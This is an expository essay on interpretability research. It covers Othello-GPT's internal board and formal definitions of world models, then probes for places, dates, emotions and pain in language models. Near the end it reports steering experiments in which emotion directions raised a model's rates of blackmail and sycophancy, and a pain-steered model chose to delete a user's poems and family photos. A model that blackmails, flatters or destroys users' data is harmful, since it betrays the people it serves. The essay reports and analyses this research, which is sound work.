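At the start, D4 and E5 are black, while D5 and E4 are white. Suppose the first three moves are E3, D3 and C5. Black's disc on E3 traps E4, which turns black. White's disc on D3 traps D4, which turns white. Black's disc on C5 traps D5 in one direction and D4 in another, and both turn black. D4 has changed colour twice, although nobody has played there.

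In chess, the list of moves shows fairly directly which piece is on a square. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that in Othello, a disc Black played three moves ago may no longer be black. Freeborn (2026) adds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the entire board, not on any simple feature of the last move.

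Othello-GPT receives only the names of squares. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the middle. Each token starts out as a random vector, so nothing in the input shows that B4 is next to C4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on the random games and 5.17% of the time after training on the human games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

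The network could not have reached this result by memorising games. Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The network's error rate on games it had not been trained on was 0.02%. Some of the same positions can arise through other openings, but the network is given only lists of moves, not positions.

### Sixty-four probes

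To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations at a given layer. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of their own misclassified only 1.7% of the squares at layer 7 of the trained network, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained one.

About 53% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Telling occupied squares from empty ones is easy, because discs never leave the board and a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list. A probe that did this perfectly but guessed colours at random would be wrong on half the occupied squares, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes, and every probe on the untrained network, had errors between 20% and 29%. Therefore,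 only the hidden-layer probes on the trained network found the colours of the discs.

Even so, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that she was unimpressed. Like the hidden-layer probe that Hewitt and Liang tested, these probes might have done the computation themselves, working out the board from a compressed copy of the moves. The comparison with an untrained network only partly answers this objection, since the trained network could have stored the moves in a form that was easier for the probes to use without computing the board.

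### Changing the board in the middle of a run

Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the network uses what the probes read. They took an unfinished game, chose one disc and altered the activations until the probe reported the opposite colour. Each step of the alteration was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the vector of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. Li and colleagues had used L to train the probe by adjusting the probe's weights. Now they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations. They repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.

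If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Across 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

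The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence because no list of moves in the training data could have led to them, so the network can't have stored the right answers. The experiment also comes close to the test for misrepresentation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, since the edited network treats a disc as white even though the moves in its input made it black.

*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a popular account of the study in The Gradient, compares the network to a crow. The crow sits outside a window, hears two friends calling out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves too. The friends then find that it has laid out seeds like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement. The parable makes the discovery look easier than it was, because the researchers couldn't simply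 see a board in Othello-GPT and had to train probes to find it.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with at most 75% with the old ones, which is about what guessing the disc colours at random would give.

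The labels matter for the same reason as in the two-letter network described earlier. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe can't combine two facts in this way, but a probe with a hidden layer can, so the original probes probably did the last step of the calculation themselves.

The new labels also made the interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors on average. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also achieved near-perfect edits.

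Nanda and colleagues took their result as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". The rules of Othello are the same for both colours, so the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The first linear probes failed because researchers had labelled the discs as black or white, the obvious categories for someone looking at a board. A failed probe shows only that one set of labels doesn't match the network's format.

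Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on the labels researchers choose. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. A researcher who tries enough labels may find some that fit by accident. The "mine" and "yours" labels are less likely to be an accidental fit because the corresponding directions also controlled the network's moves.

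Mitchell found the new result much more convincing, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. Beckmann and Queloz use it to answer a sceptical comparison with climate models. A suitable classifier could recover jet streams from the overall state of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would conclude that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a form that is much easier to read, and that changing this record changes the moves. They also projected the probes' directions onto two dimensions and found that the directions for neighbouring squares lay next to each other, roughly reproducing the grid. This finding is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of the grid even with an untrained network, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses the arrangement.

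### A formal definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a testable definition of a world model. Their definition suits Othello-GPT, as one would expect, since all three had worked on the original Othello study. It treats a network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y and splits it at some internal state Z, so that f₁ maps the input to the internal state and f₂ maps that state to the output.

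| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | a game in progress |
| α | the observation function, from W to X | writing down the moves |
| X | the input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | the first part of the network, from X to Z | the layers up to the one under study |
| Z | the internal state | the activations at that layer |
| f₂ | the rest of the network, from Z to Y | the remaining layers |
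| Y | the output | a score for each possible next move |
| M | the world model | the contents of the 64 squares |
| φ₁ | the modelling function, from W to M | looking at the board |
| g | the reading function, from Z to M | the linear probes |

The internal state Z contains a world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where the small circle means that the function on the right is applied first. In Othello, there are two ways to get from a game to the contents of the squares. One can look at the board, or one can write down the moves, run them through the first layers and apply the probes. The equation says that both must give the same answer. Since real networks make mistakes, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation.

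Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Without this restriction, g could compute the model itself, and almost any internal state would count as containing almost any model. "Simple" often means linear for g, but for φ₁ it may only mean that a person can understand the function, because the world being modelled often has no exact mathematical description.

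The definition concerns the inside of the network, so good predictions are not enough. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each list of moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't want to count that as a model of the game. A world model in their sense only has to record the current state, not predict the results of actions.

### How far Othello-GPT meets the conditions

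Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions because the basic definition also covers trivial cases.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. Formally, there must be no simple function h from X to M such that h = g ∘ f₁. Othello-GPT's board meets this condition only in part. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that a linear function of the moves can distinguish occupied squares from empty ones, so the network's activations can contain that information without any learning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the network with a random function of the same input, and the untrained network provides this comparison. Even probes with a hidden layer could not read the discs' colours from the untrained network, so the colours are the learned part of the board.

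A world model is *emergent* if it also can't simply be read from the output, meaning that no simple function h from Y to M satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g. This excludes cases in which the task itself forces the network to compute the model, as when a network trained to report sentiment contains information about sentiment. Othello-GPT's output is a list of scores for possible moves. A square with a score near zero may hold a disc of either colour, or it may be empty but not a legal move, so the legal moves alone don't reveal the board. The exact scores might contain more information, and a linear probe trained on the output would test this directly. "Emergent" is also commonly used in a different sense, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

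A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Suppose h extracts this aspect from the output, and φ₂ calculates it from the world model. The condition is then

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g,

and the aspect must vary from case to case. In Othello-GPT, h picks out the moves with the highest scores, and φ₂ is the rule that determines which moves are legal on a given board. The interventions are good evidence that this equation approximately holds, even for boards that can't occur in a game. They fit the definition a little awkwardly because the researchers edited several layers and the definition cuts the network at one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg respond that the board is present at each of these layers with varying accuracy, and that edits to a single layer also had an effect, though a smaller one.

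The strictest condition is that the world model be *causally complete*, meaning that it determines the whole output. An ideal network trained on random games would meet this condition, since it would give every legal move the same probability, and the "mine" and "yours" labels contain everything needed to find those moves. Othello-GPT does not quite behave this way. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. Editing the network's record of the board still changed its predictions in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use that record along with some shortcut. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway, so a rough rule may be good enough.

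### A collection of local rules

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network computes the board using a collection of rules of thumb. A programmer would probably write a short procedure that follows each line outward from the new disc and flips the trapped discs, using the same code for every square. In the network, one neuron in an early layer becomes active when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a new disc on A4 may well have trapped its neighbours, but the neuron also becomes active in some positions where it shouldn't, and later layers then have to correct the record.

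Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in how the network selects moves. For 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 responded almost exclusively to patterns that make one particular move legal. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which is useful because some squares, such as the corners, can't be legal moves at the beginning. Their best guess was that the network uses many independent rules of thumb, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

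Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the activity of these rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves with high accuracy, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

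A finer test gave a more mixed result. Different patterns can make a move legal, such as a diagonal line or a row. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that matched one pattern and looked at positions where only that pattern made the move legal. When squares near the centre were excluded, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of these positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons thus do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the network had other ways to recognise the move. Singh and colleagues also mention Maar (2025), *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the description of simple local rules.

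### Do the rules replace the board?

Mitchell regards the local rules as a serious complication. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale of models, which runs from a lookup table to a map, then an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system), then a full simulator. If Lin and colleagues are right, she thinks, Othello-GPT is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions using circles that moved along other circles. Othello-GPT's rules are not abstract and could not easily be adapted to a 10×10 board.

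A network can use many narrow rules and still represent the board. The activations in the middle of the network record the board, and the rules describe how earlier layers produce that record and how later layers use it. The formal definition requires g to be simple but allows f₁ and f₂ to be arbitrarily messy. The trees of Singh and colleagues presuppose a board, since most of their questions are about what is on a particular square. Symbolic AI researchers would also have seen no conflict between knowledge and a large number of narrow rules, because MYCIN's knowledge base consisted of several hundred of them.

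The network's architecture may also leave little alternative to using many separate rules. A person can update the board after every move, but a transformer can't feed its finished board for one move back into the early layers when it processes the next. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move for a whole game would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post argues that even a tidy program for checking moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a machine ran them all at once. On this view, the number of rules matters less than whether some short description could generate them all. If the neuron for A4 had exact counterparts for every other square and direction, together they would amount to an algorithm written out in full. Lin and colleagues report that the A4 rule does not carry over to other parts of the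 board in this way, which favours their interpretation.

In the second half of the game, the network often finds the legal moves before it has completed the board. To the extent that it relies on shortcuts there, the board does not explain its moves. These shortcuts also weaken any inference that a network with a world model will cope with new situations. Mitchell's example of a larger board is hard to test, since Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares. The experiments with unreachable boards offer some evidence that the network can cope, because its later layers handled positions they could never have met in training. However, these experiments provide little evidence about the early layers, because the researchers wrote the board into the activations themselves.

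### Seven more models and a second move

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, four older ones (GPT-2, T5, BART and Flan-T5) and three larger ones (Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5). They reported up to 99% accuracy when they matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. These results make it unlikely that the board representation is a peculiarity of one small network.

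With the full set of random games, all seven models had error rates below 0.1% when predicting one move and between 2.8% and 6.2% when predicting two. If both moves were equally hard and the errors independent, the two-move rate should have stayed below 0.2%. With human games, error rates rose from 3.3–13.7% for one move to 21.9–37.2% for two.

To choose a legal second move, a player has to work out how the first will change the board. The results therefore suggest that these models are much better at recording the current position than at predicting how a move will change it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only that a model record the position, but Craik's small-scale model was meant to let an organism try out actions before taking them. Someone who hears that Othello-GPT has a "world model" may assume that it can also try out moves in this way.

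### From a closed game to language

Many people drew a larger conclusion from Othello-GPT. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, wrote in *Does AI Understand the World* that the study had convincingly shown a network building a world model, and that he had "little doubt that LLMs trained on human text also build world models".

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next token, yet it represents the board internally, and that representation controls its moves. This is a clear counterexample to the inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

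Othello is an unusually favourable case, so it leaves open whether a general language model has such internal states. The moves and the rules together determine the board completely, whereas texts leave out most of what they are about and are sometimes false. Othello's world is also small, with only 64 squares, and the network has a single task that depends on the board at every step. Freeborn places Othello between toy arithmetic problems and open-ended natural language, and treats a language model's grasp of language and its grasp of the world as separate questions that need different evidence.

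The human games used to train one version of Othello-GPT are a little closer to ordinary text, because people with their own aims produced them. This version's internal board was much less accurate, with an error of at least 9.4% even for probes with a hidden layer. But it also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. Yuan and Søgaard's larger models were designed for language, but their experiment also leaves open how far the Othello results apply to ordinary text, because it tested what the models learned from Othello. Starting from weights already trained on language often made the results worse.

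Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general systems to contain at most *local* world models, which meet the definition only for some part of the world or some kinds of input. They cite a 2021 study in which a language model read English descriptions of actions in a small artificial setting. The model's activations encoded the resulting state of affairs, but there was no evidence that this information affected how the model processed text about anything else.

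## Places, dates and emotions decoded from language models

General language models learn from text about almost everything, so researchers can search them for a record of the real world rather than of a game board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict where each place is and when each person died. The probes did well, and Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

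### A map read from names

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" used six sets of names with known positions or dates. One contained 39,585 places around the world, and another contained 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. The others covered places in the United States, places in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines. The probes took as input the activations at the last token of each name.

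Coordinates and years are quantities, so the score is not a percentage of right answers but

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, linear probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for the dates of headlines, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. Probes with a hidden layer scored only slightly higher. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

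Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe like this might learn the geography from its training data instead of reading it from the network. Suppose the network records only which country each place is in, such as Lyon in France and Osaka in Japan. The probe is trained on the coordinates of many French places, so it can learn to output the middle of France whenever the "France" feature is active. It would score well even though the network contained only country labels.

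To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each target place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 in the 70B model. The probes usually got the missing country's direction right but not its distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network has coordinates of its own, but they could not rule out a hierarchy of labels that doesn't follow national borders.

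Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on a few neurons. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work that "was written in 19". Setting one "space neuron" to zero mostly made the model worse at predicting climate codes, and setting another to zero often made it worse at predicting the word "Europe". So the network uses some states that vary with date and region. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not shift a city's coordinates inside the model and check whether it then gave the city different neighbours, which would be the counterpart of flipping a disc in Othello-GPT. They also wrote that their findings were not yet a "dynamic causal world model".

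### The same probes on static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings instead of a language model's activations. He used three ready-made sets (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), each with 300 numbers per word. For a name such as "Caspian Sea", he averaged the vectors for its words or, in some cases, used a vector for the whole phrase. He kept the same places, historical figures, type of probe and division into training and test names as in the original study.

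Static word vectors are a harder comparison than the untrained network used as a control for Othello-GPT, because they already contain what an algorithm can learn by counting which words occur near each other. If the same information can be decoded from them, a high score doesn't show that the network has *learned* a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a simple function of the names would do nearly as well.

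The static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, and the smaller Pythia-2.8B reached 0.74 and 0.70. Averaging the transformers' input vectors over a name's tokens gave scores close to those of the static vectors, so most of the gain came from processing inside the network.

To examine what the transformers had gained, Barenholtz scored a predictor that was given each place's true country and guessed the average position of that country's places in the training set. It got an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the language models. A predictor given only the century of each person's death got an R² of 1.00 after rounding. An R² calculated over the whole world, or over almost 3,000 years, is therefore a poor measure of anything finer than countries and centuries.

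To measure how well the predictions ordered places within a country, he subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions and correlated the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 in Llama-2-7B, 0.20 in Pythia and 0.06 in GloVe, and the correlations for longitude were lower. Within centuries, no correlation was above 0.12. The coarse sorting was also imprecise, as half of the Llama-2-7B predictions for year of death were wrong by 95 years or more.

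Another of his analyses suggests that the activations contain more local order than this. He removed the part of them that a linear function could predict from a place's country. The overall R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. The first probe had presumably relied mostly on directions that separate countries, because those reduce the total error most. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 might produce the same result by encoding labels for regions within a country, but this is the best evidence in his data that it encodes more about location than static vectors do.

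Ambiguous names explain some of the remaining gap. Gurnee and Tegmark counted 31 Washington Counties in the United States, and averaging the word vectors in the name gives all of them the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a static vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table covers the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test set that have such a vector.

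| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
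| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama-2-7B's on years of death. Large errors dominate R², though, and Pythia's location error for a typical place is less than half that of the article vectors. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because someone has already worked out which Washington County is meant, while a transformer has to infer this from the name. Both the vectors and the place names also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz offers the vectors only as an existence proof that fixed associations between words are enough for most of the decoding once the right place or person is identified.

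None of these systems could predict the coordinates of a continent that was missing from the probe's training data. When the Americas were left out, the typical error in longitude for Llama-2-7B was about 150 degrees. The transformers did a little better with missing periods of history, scoring 0.11 and 0.19, while all the static vectors scored below zero. But a linear probe may be a poor tool for this test. If locations lie on a curved surface in the activations, a flat approximation fitted to four continents could be very inaccurate for the fifth.

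Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy can't show that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them. Researchers still publish decoding results without his control. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) put American presidents' speeches in chronological order by projecting their embeddings onto an axis from early to late examples. They took the result as support for the view that language models form models of time. For news articles, they compared this kind of axis with axes built from randomly assigned examples. That comparison can rule out noise, but not the possibility that the axis follows changes in vocabulary.

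Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, decoded spatial relations almost perfectly from prompts such as "The cup is above the table." Static vectors would presumably do well here too, since the prompt contains the word "above". But they can't explain the effects of steering, which the study also reports, or the geometry of the directions for pairs such as "above and left", if that geometry goes beyond adding up the words.

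### How word counts can produce a map

It may seem strange that counting words could reveal where a town is. A small invented case shows how it works. Four towns lie at the corners of a square, with A in the northwest, B in the northeast, C in the southwest and D in the southeast. Neighbouring towns share roads, rivers and football leagues, so people often mention them together. Suppose all four names are equally common, and any two would appear in the same passage 10 times if writers mixed them at random. The actual counts are these:

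| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| **B** | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| **C** | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| **D** | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The entries for a town with itself count passages that mention it twice. A standard way to compare such counts with chance is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is how often two words occur together and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs at all. Here it is the logarithm of the count divided by 10, so it is 2 for a town with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposite corners.

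Algorithms for static embeddings look for vectors whose products approximate these values. The product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For the four towns, three numbers each are enough:

- A = (1, −0.71, 0.71)
- B = (1, 0.71, 0.71)
- C = (1, −0.71, −0.71)
- D = (1, 0.71, −0.71)

The product of A and B is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the product of A and D is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as required. Each vector's second number is negative in the west and positive in the east, and the third separates south from north. The vectors contain a map, although the only input was a table of counts. The algorithm could also have produced a rotated or mirrored map, because rotating or mirroring it leaves all the products unchanged. A probe that has learned the coordinates of A, B and C fixes the orientation, and it will put D in the right place because D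 = B + C − A.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out the general theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their central assumption is that how often two words occur together relative to chance depends only on the distance between the things they name. January and March should then be as strongly associated as June and August. In Wikipedia this is roughly true of months and years, with the association fading exponentially as the interval grows.

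From this assumption they proved what shape the vectors must take. Months form a circle, and the two largest components of the vector for month m are proportional to

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12).

Smaller components repeat the pattern at higher frequencies. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can read off the year because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and using more waves makes the reading more precise. The predicted shapes also appeared in the activations of large language models. The 48 contiguous American states are irregularly positioned, so the team had to calculate the predictions for them numerically. These predictions agreed well with both word embeddings and a language model.

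The map does not depend on place names occurring next to each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from their statistics, and the months still formed a circle. The rest of the vocabulary also carries the order of the months, because words like "ski" occur more with "December" than with "August", and words like "beach" do the reverse. Similarly, Barenholtz found that the vectors of eastern place names tend to be closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors of western place names to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

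This explains where the map comes from, but it doesn't show that the map is an illusion. Word counts have this structure because seasons and distances affect what people write about. The theory also covers only fixed associations. In one of the team's examples, context showing that "May" is a month makes the circle of months rounder from layer to layer, and the team has no theory of that yet. To test whether a language model goes beyond associations, Barenholtz suggests using names whose described location or date conflicts with what the names suggest. For instance, a story might move Oslo to the coast of Chile, and a researcher could check whether the decoded position and the model's answers match Oslo's location in the story or its real one.

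### Emotions in stories that never name them

Similarly, in 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correlate with 171 human emotion concepts, as *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) recounts. To find these directions, the researchers had Claude write short stories in which a character feels one of the emotions. The direction for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the other stories, after some clean-up with neutral dialogues. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions have similar directions, and the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

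The stories could not contain the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so that the directions would capture the concept and not the word. Barenholtz replies that this removes the word but leaves the vocabulary associated with it. In the original study's example for "desperate", a man is out of work, facing arrest and separated from his wife. Each detail is described in words that often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

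The original stories are not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that an independent replication had generated with the same prompt and a smaller model. He scored the directions by AUC, the probability that a random story about the emotion gets a higher value than a random story about another emotion (0.5 is chance). Averaged static vectors reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics and identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories. Directions made only from the vectors of the emotion words reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. On Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word lowered the score by only about one point.

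The same problem affects other studies. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a dataset without emotion words and infers that differences in the activations must come from the model's emotion mechanism rather than from the input. Excluding emotion words isn't enough to support that inference, because texts about different emotions still differ in most of their other words. Barenholtz's version of the experiment doesn't use Claude's own stories or activations, so it tests Sofroniew and colleagues' method, not their exact result. It also can't address the scenarios in which they changed a single quantity and kept the wording almost constant.

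### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched 25 open-weight models for a direction specific to pain. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, such as a knife slicing into a finger, and control sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral events. Every sentence ended with "I feel:". The direction is the average activation for the painful sentences minus the average for the controls.

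On sentences left out of the fitting, the pain direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. The pain direction at first seemed almost unrelated to the direction for fear, largely because the controls that the researchers had subtracted included the fear sentences. When they measured both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical, and static vectors showed nearly the same change. Static vectors did much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71), which the language models could do in every case.

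In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues responded with a test that static vectors fail. They wrote 420 short conversations and measured how strongly each one activated the pain direction. Conversations in which the user insulted, gaslighted or threatened the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above the average, and those in which the user was suffering scored 0.60 below it. This gap was 1.03, compared with between −0.44 and 0.30 for four sets of static vectors. They also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"). This lowered the score in at least 22 of the 25 models, so the score depends on more than which words occur.

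What else the direction responds to is less clear. The two kinds of conversation differ in content as well as target, since one contains hostility and the other grief or illness. The activations also come from the point where the model is about to reply, so the direction might track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own.

### What steering adds

Static word vectors produce no behaviour, so this control doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers change a model's internal state and observe what it does. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion directions to Claude's activations, which changed its preferences and its rates of blackmail and sycophancy. An average of word vectors could not have predicted these changes. Researchers did not test most of the place and date probes in this way.

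The experiment does not settle whether the directions should be named after emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* argues that stories about desperate people also describe desperate situations, so the method cannot tell whether a direction stands for an emotion or for the kind of situation that goes with it. Steering would change behaviour in either case. McDermott's renaming test applies here again, because the intervention would work equally well if the direction were called G0034.

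The steering experiments on pain had more controls. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction during neutral prompts, all 25 models first expressed vague discomfort, then said they were worthless or a failure, and finally produced repetition or nonsense. In a second experiment, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and the photos of their children, and the other did nothing. Without steering, the model never chose deletion. With the pain direction added, it chose deletion in 75% of trials, compared with 59% for sadness, 13% for random directions of the same size and 3% for fear. When the other button turned on a lamp, the model chose deletion in 83% of trials with pain and only 10% with sadness. The model's accuracy on factual questions did not change.

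The direction has a strong and fairly specific effect, but the effect doesn't look much like pain. People and animals in pain try to make it stop, but the steered model pressed a free button labelled as relieving its pain less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%). The steered model's choices may not show a preference for harm either, because when asked which button was better and which was worse, it gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions for 52% of the prompts. These effects appeared within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, little changed, and at one and a half times the strength, the choices depended on which button came first.

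Adding this direction to a model's activations shows what it can do at an artificial strength, but not that models use it in ordinary conversations. When users insulted the model and nobody added anything to its activations, the direction was active, but the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 trials. Tagliabue and colleagues also removed the direction from the weights, and 24 of the 25 models answered hostile users much as before. They point out that the models had shown no distress in these conversations before the removal, so this test could hardly have found a difference. Only removal or patching at natural strengths could show what the direction normally does.

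### About the world or about text

Even if researchers showed that a model uses its map of cities to answer questions, it would be unclear whether the map represents the cities themselves or only the ways people write about them.

On the account in Williams (2025), *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a set of internal states can represent a set of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things and the system exploits this correspondence. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, and the rat seems to use this pattern to plan routes. The second condition is needed because there are so many possible relations that almost anything mirrors something. Exploiting the correspondence means that the system's processing is sensitive to the relations among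 its states, and that its success at some task depends on how well those relations match the ones among the things outside.

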